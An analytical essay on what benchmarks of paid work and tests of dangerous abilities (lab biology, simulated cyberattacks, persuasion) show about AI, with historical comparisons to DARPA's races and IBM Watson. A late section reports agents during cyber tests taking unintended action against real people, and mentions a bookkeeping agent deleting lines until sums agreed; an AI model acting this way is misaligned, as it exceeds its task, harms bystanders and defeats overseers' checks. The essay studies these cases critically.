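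These tests even disagree about whether longer jobs are harder for agents. METR's time horizon relies on agents doing worse at tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety didn't find this pattern in its freelance projects, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Agents finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. A time horizon therefore can't predict how an agent will do on this mixture of jobs, though it may still work for programming.

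### Judges who say yes too often

Human judgement is expensive, so testers would like to use AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the agent's files, compared them with the professional's, and decided whether a client would accept the work. The Center adjusted the judge until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, close to the 3.3% that human judges accepted. The Center then tried the judge on two newer models.

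| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge's rates were 2.9 times too high for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 times too high for Opus 4.8. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to deliver an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge must open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and AI agents are still poor at using such programs.

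A judge can be right about most projects and still get the automation rate badly wrong. The human judges accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, and the AI judge accepted 43. If the AI judge recognised all 15 good projects, it wrongly accepted 28 of the 225 bad ones, so it was right about 88% of the projects but nearly tripled the score. Wrongly accepting 12% of bad work would inflate the score much less on GDPval, where most of the work was acceptable.

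The Center found that the AI judge ranked the models nearly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. It concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress, which seems fair for large differences. But people accepted a third more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5 (20 against 15), while the AI judge accepted almost as many from one as from the other (45 and 43).

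AA-Briefcase relies on AI judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of three models from different companies, one of which decides each check. The judge receives the agent's submission and the check but not the source files, so it can't verify doubtful figures against them. But deciding whether a memo contains a particular conclusion is easier than deciding whether a client would accept a bathroom design. If these judges are also too lenient, the true figure is below 3%.

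Under30CEO reports that human experts agreed only 71% of the time on a sample of GDPval's tasks. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on the Remote Labor Index, but nearly all the work in that first round was bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of it without looking would agree 94% of the time, because they would almost always both reject it. The 94.4% figure therefore gives little assurance that judges would agree about good work, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

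Agents' Last Exam uses programs instead of human or AI judges to mark answers. One task is to calculate legal fees from a billing register. A program can check whether the total is correct, but it can't judge whether the lawyer should have charged for those hours.

### Harness, time and money

The harness can double a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8% on the spreadsheet test in OpenAI's Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index when it worked by typing commands, and 0.8% when it operated a desktop with mouse and keyboard. Sometimes the harness makes little difference, and the Chinese model MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam in both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A factor of two matters to anyone choosing a product, but it is much smaller than the nearly thirtyfold gap between scores on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tests.

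Time limits seem to explain little of the difference in scores between tests. GDPx allows eight hours by default and the Remote Labor Index allows 24, but their scores are similar. AA-Briefcase allows an agent 500 turns, where a turn is one step by the model. Claude Opus 5 used 103 on average and finished in 36 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so most of its runs can't have come near the limit.

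The cost of running an agent gives a rough idea of how big the tasks are. An average run by GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench cost $1.01, while Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task on AA-Briefcase. The models have different prices, so the comparison is inexact, but an office chore on ShellBench is plainly a smaller job than a strategy paper for a company board. ShellBench's scores are higher partly because its tasks are smaller.

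Some models may score low because safety measures make them refuse tasks they could do. SemiAnalysis notes that filters meant to prevent misuse lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

### Whose jobs

The tests cover different parts of the economy. The Remote Labor Index includes work from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out anything that needs a team. SemiAnalysis left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects AI to earn its early revenue in other fields. Its test gives 11 fields equal weight. If Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in both finance and law, it must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine fields to reach 12% overall. Giving finance and law half the total weight, as a bank might, would then lower its score to about 7%.

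Tests of the same profession can disagree as well. Nearly every model got zero on the legal work in GDPx, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 46% on a legal benchmark by Snorkel AI. The best model on Snorkel AI's finance benchmark scored 25%. Readers can therefore infer little about how hard a test's tasks will be from the occupation it covers. Agents' Last Exam has only two legal tasks among its 122, too few to settle which of the two legal results is more accurate.

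Scores within a single test can also span most of the range found across tests. Sun and colleagues found that agents fully passed fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier of the original Agents' Last Exam, averaged over the main combinations of model and harness. The best agent passed about a quarter of the tasks overall. Someone could accurately report either number as a result on real professional work.

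### What carries over between tests

The tests agree most on which models are stronger. On both the Remote Labor Index and AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8, which beat GPT-5.5. On both Agents' Last Exam and ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon beat Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each match would happen by chance one time in six, and both would happen one time in 36. This is decent evidence that the tests measure something in common, and it fits Desai and colleagues' finding that short text benchmarks rank models similarly.

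The agreement is weaker among the leading models. On Agents' Last Exam, only four tasks out of 122 separate the first model from the fourth, a gap that chance could easily explain. Different models lead on AA-Briefcase, GDPx and ShellBench. The ranking can also depend on which part of the work matters most. When Claude Opus 5 took the lead on AA-Briefcase in July, its analysis was much better than Fable 5's, but GPT-5.6 Sol's documents looked more professional. A buyer can use these tests to rule out weak models, but should try the best few on its own work.

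The tests also show the same direction of change, at least those with more than one set of results. The best rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. The best pass rate on Agents' Last Exam rose from about a quarter in June to 45.9% in November, though version 1.1 uses a different selection of tasks, all public. On AA-Briefcase, newer models keep overtaking older ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* rates models on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds that one model beats the other. In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,811 points, 158 more than Opus 5. On the usual scale, that means Sonnet 5.5 would win about 71% of their comparisons.

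An Elo rating, however, doesn't show how good the work is. Sonnet 5.5 could have the same rating whether it satisfied every check on 5% of the tasks or on 30%. The same applies to GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval in which AI judges compare models with each other. A model could lead that ranking without matching a professional on most tasks.

The rate of improvement on one test is a poor guide to the rate on another, because strict marking distorts it. If an agent has to get 20 independent parts of a job right, improving from 80% to 90% on each part raises its share of faultless jobs from about 1% to 12%. Another five points on each part raise it to 36%. A test that counts only faultless jobs would therefore show almost no progress at first and then a leap, even if the agent improved steadily on the parts. So the Remote Labor Index's sixfold rise doesn't mean that agents became six times as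 good, and agents may be improving even when their scores are near zero.

The absolute score carries over least from one test to another, because tasks have no natural size. The charity's accounts could be one task with 20 parts or 20 separate tasks. The agent in the example above scores 12% if the test's maker treats them as one task and 90% if the maker treats them as 20, though the charity gets the same books either way. A claim that AI can do 3% or 85% of office work therefore means little unless it includes the size of the tasks, the information supplied and the standard for accepting the result.

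## What realistic tests have shown about particular fears

The tests of paid work measure whether an agent can do something useful, and testers can measure harmful work in much the same way. Since 2025 they have run trials in a biology laboratory, attacks on simulated company networks, and persuasion contests against professionals. To design these tests, they had to replace a general fear with a narrower claim, so a result can settle much of the claim but leave most of the fear unresolved.

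### Beginners in a biology laboratory

AI models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Many people in biosecurity therefore fear that a chatbot could teach a beginner to make a dangerous virus. But laboratory work also depends on manual and visual skills, which written tests don't measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory of whether AI models help novices with biology. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that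 together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though even this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

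Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

The trial's main weakness is that few participants succeeded. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a repeat would need a little over 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many.

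The result is still evidence against the strongest version of the fear, that a 2025 chatbot makes a beginner many times more likely to succeed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

It's much harder to say what the trial means for the models of late 2026. The newest models participants could use were GPT-5, which arrived six weeks into the eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived in the last week. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong, and people who are more used to AI might get more out of it. But the trial was also easier than the scenario people fear, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials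 or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial gives someone who already feared newer models little reason to worry more or less.

### A simulated company under attack

A second fear is that AI agents will break into computer networks without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks it builds for agents to attack. Attacking one range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

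In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

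The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The better evidence is that the newer version also completed a second range in three of ten attempts, where the April version had got stuck.

The simulation leaves out much of what would stop a real attacker. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

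The missing alarms matter more than they may seem to, because an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how many attempts they get. If attempts are independent and failure has no consequences, a 30% success rate gives a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But if the first failure alerts a security team, the attacker may not get a second attempt. The same score could therefore mean near-certain success against one company and a 30% chance, or less, against another.

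### Was the alarm over Mythos misplaced?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and commentators were soon worrying that children might blow up the power grid by accident. Marcus responded the next day with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* (Marcus). He wrote that the system in Anthropic's demonstration had an easier job than a real attacker because a protective layer called sandboxing was off. He also argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors.

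The first reason is a good one, and AISI's own caveats support it. The second is a reason for calm about Anthropic's announcement but not about cyberattacks, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The third was a judgement about the size of the advance, and the results on AISI's range give some support to both sides. Six more steps than Opus 4.6 is an incremental gain, but it was enough for the model to reach the end of the range for the first time.

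In May Marcus called the panic over Mythos misplaced, but he was writing about METR's chart of software tasks and again objecting to its 50% success threshold. His objection is fair if someone wants to employ the agent, but weaker if they want to use it for attacks, because an attacker can tolerate many failures, just as a spammer can tolerate a 5% success rate.

By June, Anthropic had added guardrails and put the model on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that the world had not ended, and compared the episode with 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release and later released it anyway. He summed up the pattern as "scare, hype, release". But the two quiet months before the release are weak evidence, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model and we can't tell what would have happened otherwise. The release is also consistent both with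 the danger never having been serious and with the guardrails having dealt with it.

Later results suggest that Marcus was right about the immediate danger but wrong about how long the calm would last. In December AISI reported on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. The newer model's median run cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

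The newer model succeeded in all twelve runs on this range, which implies a true success rate there above about 74%, by the same method used for the treasurer's interval. The runs are much weaker evidence of how it would do on other networks, because all twelve were on the same one.

That network was also easier than AISI had intended, because a configuration error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond, that one of Windows' standard defences was off for technical reasons, and that the models ran without their safeguards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

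AISI nevertheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is reasonable if it refers to the models' skill, since a larger budget, better software or a human guide might have improved their performance. But the results are not a floor for how well the models would do against a company with people watching the network, because adding defenders could only make the attack harder. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly said that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought, however, that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

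Evidence from outside the tests points to a more ordinary danger. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no powers that ordinary criminals lacked, but the attacks became faster, more persistent and cheaper. When an attack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions' online services in Britain in November, the prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but investigators had not yet confirmed this.

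People who feared more attacks have been right so far, but no public case supports the fear that agents would defeat well-defended organisations on their own. AISI has not yet published a test on a range with active defenders, which would come closest to such a case. Companies that wait for that test face the evidence dilemma on a small scale, since most of what the NCSC recommends would be worth doing whatever the test found.

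### Debate champions and canvassers

A third fear is that AI will talk people into things. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 people. AISI supported the work, which also involved the University of Oxford. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

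For the human side, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and the winners of a tournament among ordinary people by 5.6.

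Many of the debaters then came back for two days of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to a human's length and pace. It normally wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater wrote about 54 in a minute and a half. Under those limits, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number predicted persuasiveness very well. Whether the claims were accurate hardly mattered, and participants were poor at telling when they were not.

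This explains the advantage, but the advantage still matters in practice because nobody who uses AI to persuade people will slow it down to be fair. It also suggests that the advantage could be smaller in speech, where an AI can't deliver 300 words all at once, but the researchers tested only text.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence on average and the AI by 21.3 pence, which is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is well supported.

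Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the conversations about the charity, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

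The participants were also paid to take part, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to spend 15 minutes with its chatbot. If one voter in a hundred agreed, and responded as these participants did, average opinion among all voters would move by 0.13 points on the day and by 0.02 points some months later. A chatbot that people already used every day might reach far more of them, and repeated conversations might make the effect last. Hackenburg and colleagues list repetition among the things to test next.

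The study supports the claim that AI can out-argue skilled people in a text chat, but it is evidence against the idea that one such chat changes minds permanently. It doesn't show whether AI will swing an election, because that depends on who gets access to voters, how often, and what the other side does with the same tools.

### Why ability does not predict jobs

Of the fears about AI, losing work is the one people most often try to settle with benchmarks. Marcus guessed that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and that the number of jobs AI could replace entirely would therefore remain small, at least for now. Claude Fable 5's later score of 15.8% makes the guess about the score look reasonable. His conclusion about jobs may be right too, but people can lose work without AI replacing anyone entirely. If an agent takes over a fifth of the work of five bookkeepers, their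 employer may keep only four.

A high score would not show that AI will reduce the demand for human work. Suppose a firm keeps the books of 100 charities, and an agent cuts the human work on each set from ten hours to five. If the number of clients stays the same, the firm needs 500 hours of human work instead of 1,000. If it halves its price and grows to 250 clients, it needs 1,250 hours and must hire. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but the outcome depends on how many small charities had gone without a bookkeeper because they couldn't afford one, which no test of the agent could measure.

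Employers may also act before agents can do the work. A manager who expects agents to be good at bookkeeping by next year might stop hiring trainees now, and those jobs would disappear even if the agents turned out to be useless.

Economists at Stanford studied payroll records, focusing on workers aged 22 to 25, who are often beginners and do the simpler parts of a job. They found that employment of these workers had fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is more direct evidence about employment than any benchmark provides, but it is a correlation, and AI may not be the cause.

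Remote work is a rival explanation for young workers losing ground. Many of the jobs that a language model can help with consist of reading and writing at a computer, which people can also do from home. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so an employer whose staff rarely come in might prefer experienced applicants even without AI. Researchers could test this by comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much of the work people do at home. If young workers lost ground only in jobs done mostly from home, AI would be the less likely cause. The comparison would also show roughly how much each cause contributes if both play a part.

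### Agents that went beyond the task

Agents sometimes act outside their instructions, as AISI found in July 2026 while testing their skill at cyberattacks. The agents had internet access, and the developers' safety filters were off. After its security monitoring flagged unexpected activity on a testing system, AISI discovered that agents had taken sustained action against real people in a small number of runs, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector in which agents did things during tests that their operators had not intended.

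AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, after tightening control of internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time.

Nobody learned about the behaviour in these tests from a score. Somebody also has to watch what the agent does, because a scorer checks only for what its designer thought of in advance. If it checks only whether the agent reached its goal, an agent that harmed a bystander on the way will get full marks, much like the bookkeeping agent that deleted lines until the sums agreed.

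A benchmark of ordinary size can also miss behaviour that is rare but causes serious problems in use. If an agent went badly beyond its instructions in one run out of a thousand, a benchmark of 100 runs would show no sign of this about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). A company that started 10,000 runs a day would have around ten incidents daily.

The incidents prove that such behaviour happens, but nobody can calculate how often without a count of all the runs in which it could have happened. They also don't show what agents do in ordinary use, where the safety filters are on. A useful estimate would need both incident reports and the number of runs behind them, but most of those runs take place inside companies that don't have to publish either.

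Realism can also make tests riskier. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, but that access let the agents reach people outside the test. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer for outsiders but makes the test slightly less like the attack people fear. When CRUX tested an agent on the App Store, the worst likely outcome was a bad app, and it could warn Apple afterwards. Testers who study dangerous abilities can't always safely wait until after the test to warn people.

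### Which fears gained and which lost

An AI takeover might require breaking into networks and persuading people, so test results on these abilities are relevant to that fear in a way that a failed attempt to book a summer camp is not. The results raise the probability of a takeover somewhat but, like a longer time horizon, they are little evidence that agents would pursue harmful goals or that people would fail to stop them.

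| Fear | Effect of the evidence so far | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can break into company networks alone | Gained support, for networks without active defenders | A range with a security team responding |
| AI makes ordinary cyberattacks cheaper and more frequent | Gained support, mainly from attacks outside the tests | Confirmed findings on how attackers used AI |
| AI can out-argue skilled people | Gained support, for text chats | Trials in speech and with larger stakes |
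| One chat with an AI changes minds for good | Lost support | Trials of repeated conversations |
| Chatbots make beginners many times better at laboratory virology | Lost support, for models of mid-2025 | A larger trial with current models |
| Agents act outside their instructions | Gained support, from incidents | Incident reports with the number of runs |
| AI is taking beginners' jobs | Out of reach of ability tests, and unsettled in the payroll data | Comparisons that separate AI from remote work |
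| AI systems will take over | Largely out of reach | Evidence about agents' conduct as well as their skill |

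## Whether public tests have made the debate less exaggerated

Test results can weaken a fear or a sales claim without anyone toning down what they say in public. People drew large conclusions from public tests of AI long before chatbots existed. Two contests, a robot race across a desert and a television quiz, show how well those conclusions held up.

### The race that ended at mile seven

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted faster progress on driverless military vehicles. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could drive itself 142 miles across the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, a Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about 5% of the course, which was 7.5 miles according to DARPA (2014) and 7.4 according to Popular Science's *DARPA’s Debacle in the Desert* (2004).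 It stopped on the edge of a drop-off with its front wheels spinning and on fire. A 32,000-pound truck called TerraMax stopped after 1.2 miles because of some bushes.

*DARPA's GRAND CHALLENGE* (2004), an article in the defence newsletter BATTLESPACE Updates, took the result of that year's race as proof that robot technology was immature. That was true at the time, but in October 2005 five vehicles finished the 132-mile course of DARPA's second race. Stanford University's car won in 6 hours 53 minutes. Another of the five, TerraMax, took nearly 13 hours and missed the time limit. All but one of the 23 finalists got further than the best vehicle had in 2004.

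The score of 7.4 miles made the technology look further from success than it was. A narrow mountain road began after mile four, and the Humvee stopped just before some 15 miles of easy driving. It had also rolled over in a test ten days earlier, and its sensors had not worked as well since. Because one fault could end a run, a team could get a terrible score even if it was only a few repairs away from finishing. Some teams complained that DARPA should have run the course in the other direction. Popular Science considered this debatable, because that end had its own steep ridge about 12 miles in.

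The organisers had encouraged high hopes. Colonel Jose Negron, the race manager, had said for months that there would be a winner. His deputy, Tom Strat, was more careful. Just before the start, he told reporters he couldn't say whether the vehicles would go one mile or 20, but that the event was already a great success, which no result could have disproved. Later that month William Whittaker, who led the Humvee team, took more of a risk by writing that somebody would complete the race in September or October 2005. DARPA had already announced a second race for that autumn, so he was predicting that somebody would finish it, and he was right.

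Successful tests could also mislead people about how soon a technology would be ready. In 2007, six of 11 teams completed a DARPA course through a staged city, where their vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other moving cars. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, didn't open a taxi service without human drivers to the general public in Phoenix until 2020.

A vehicle could win a prize in a race and still be far too unreliable to use as a taxi, because it only has to finish the race once. Suppose a vehicle has a 50% chance of finishing a 132-mile course and is equally likely to fail on any mile. It would fail about once every 190 miles on average (132 / ln 2), and a busy taxi could cover that distance in a day or so.

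### Watson after the quiz

In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600. The win reflected real progress, since an early version in 2006 had answered only about 15% of a set of old clues correctly. A third party drew the contest's clues at random from shows that had never aired, a safeguard that many later benchmarks lack.

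But Watson's winnings partly reflected fast reactions, which are little use to a doctor choosing a treatment. Contestants in the game buzz in to answer, and Watson could press its button within about eight thousandths of a second of the signal. A person who waits for the signal needs tenths of a second.

IBM soon announced that it would offer Watson for medical use, and the technology press looked forward to "Dr. Watson". Four years later, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that the expected revolution hadn't come. IBM had tuned the winning version for one trivia game. A *Jeopardy!* clue has a single correct response, but some lung-cancer decisions had no published answer, so Watson had to learn from what specialists did. Hospitals' electronic records were also full of errors, and their structure suited administrators better than doctors.

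Some people in medical computing felt that the publicity around Watson's contest had also obscured less famous systems. Massachusetts General Hospital, for example, had developed a program that analyzed medical records, and doctors used it in more than 3.5 million patient encounters in a single year.

In 2017 the health news site STAT investigated Watson for Oncology, a product that recommends cancer treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of the investigation, reports that the recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Most of the public research measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors. Agreement was about 33% in an unpublished Danish study and as high as 96% for some cancers elsewhere.

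Neither figure shows whether Watson helped patients. If it agreed with the doctors every time, it would add nothing to their judgement, though it might save them time. If it disagreed, that might be because Danish doctors treat cancer differently from New York doctors. Researchers would have had to track patients' outcomes to find out whether the advice was good.

A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas cost $62 million over more than four years, according to the technology magazine CIO, and the hospital shelved it. The university's audit examined how people had managed the project and did not judge how well the system worked, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. IBM called the pilot a success. The cause of the project's failure is not established, so the failure does not prove that Watson's medical advice was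 bad. IBM later agreed to sell its Watson Health data and analytics business for an undisclosed sum, as Healthcare Innovation's *IBM Sells Off Watson Health Assets* (2022) reported.

### How contests drive the field

DARPA also did a lot to make benchmarks the standard way of doing AI research. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces them to the agency's Common Task Framework, which had researchers compete on the same problem with the same data and scoring. DARPA had the money and authority to make this the norm. The framework was designed to compare machine-learning systems, but scientists now also use benchmarks to support claims it was not designed to test.

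The best-known defence of this way of working is *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) by the statistician David Donoho. He attributes AI's rapid progress to three habits: sharing data, sharing code, and competing on public challenges with a leaderboard. Where all three are standard, a researcher can rerun somebody else's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing, and see whether the score goes up. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility", and it lets good ideas spread very quickly.

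Donoho doubts that any particular technology was essential. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, became dominant after a program called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. He thinks that if another method had won, money and talent would have gone to that method and improved it in much the same way. This is hard to test, but he cites later work on a different kind of program that could have matched AlexNet's result with much less computing power.

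Donoho's account also gives a reason to doubt that public tests will calm the debate, because in his view they help create the exaggeration. He thinks the steady stream of new records from contests leads outsiders to suspect that a mysterious power is emerging inside AI laboratories.

His explanation is plausible, but it fits open academic research better than it fits the leading models of 2026, whose makers keep most of their code and training data secret. These makers still compete on public tests, but outsiders can't rerun their work. Explaining why AI is improving quickly also doesn't show that the results will be harmless.

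Sociologists have studied the drawbacks of this competition. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking creates a "scientific monoculture". Several older approaches to AI declined quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, because its scores rise reliably when developers use more data and computing power. A researcher who needs a record score to publish in a prestigious journal has little reason to try an unproven method.

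Koch and Peterson largely agree with Donoho that contests direct money and talent towards whatever wins, but Donoho admires the speed of progress while Koch and Peterson worry about the ideas that people abandon. Deep learning may have displaced its rivals simply because it worked better, which would weaken both accounts.

Which model ranks first can also depend on luck. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that machine-learning research should value ideas above leaderboards, cites findings that the choice of test often matters more than a method's merits. Random variation between runs can be larger than the reported improvement. Newspapers that announce a new leader every month may therefore be reporting chance differences.

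### How a 2.5% score became a 97% failure

A benchmark result can change when people repeat it outside the research paper. In October 2025, the best agent tested on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the freelance projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* restated this result as a claim that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks".

The arithmetic is about right, but the description is too broad because the index leaves out any work that requires talking to the client. Someone whose remote job is answering customers' questions would learn little from the figure.

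The rest of the page is more careful. It lists jobs that agents did well, such as audio mixing and simple web tools, and says the gap between agents and people is closing. But it also encourages readers to mention the study to anyone who claims AI will replace all remote workers within five years. That forecast may well be wrong, but a score from one month in 2025 is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2030.

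By July 2026, the best score had risen more than sixfold to 15.8%. A copy of the page saved on 4 August still had the old headline and no newer score. This is common, because news sites rarely update old articles. A reader who finds such a page through a search may take it as a description of current AI, especially if it has no date. Writers could reduce the problem by putting the month and the model's name next to every score.

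Wonkette's *AI May Be 'Coming For Our Jobs,' But It Really Sucks* drew a similar conclusion from the same 2.5% figure. It told readers that they "definitely don't have to worry yet" and predicted that they wouldn't have to for a long time. The article is stronger than many reports of benchmark scores in one respect, because it shows some of the work. A freelancer and an AI system each drew a floor plan from the same sketch, and the AI's version was plainly a different apartment. Even readers who know nothing about benchmarks can see that a client would reject it. But the pictures don't show how quickly agents were improving.

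The same index has also been used to argue the opposite. When Christiano warned about an AI takeover, he cited the rise in results on a freelance benchmark, probably this one. People who used the index for reassurance had quoted an early level, from before that rise.

Journalists and companies also call such results a "reality check". United Nations University used the phrase for a score of 2.5%, Snorkel AI for a pass rate of about a quarter on Agents' Last Exam, and Rubio-Licht for ShellBench, where the best model completed 62.5% of tasks. The phrase implies that people had expected higher scores. Snorkel AI did name the forecast it was testing, but without a stated forecast, the phrase could apply to almost any score below 100%.

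### Choosing the better score

AI's promoters also leave out the conditions behind a score. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3. This fits the model's 99.9% score in the more generous harness, but it scored 62.7% in the organiser's standard harness, which leaves plenty of room for a better model to improve on it.

Switching between the two can also make Astra appear to have improved. If one article reports 62.7% and another reports 99.9% a month later, readers may credit the model with a 37-point gain that came only from changing the software around it. A sceptic could make Astra look worse by comparing its lower result with a rival's best.

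Developers now cite tests of real work as well as puzzles and exams, as OpenAI did with GDPval and Agents' Last Exam. These tests improve on a launch speech because readers can look up the tasks and how the testers marked them. They also give other researchers something specific to dispute.

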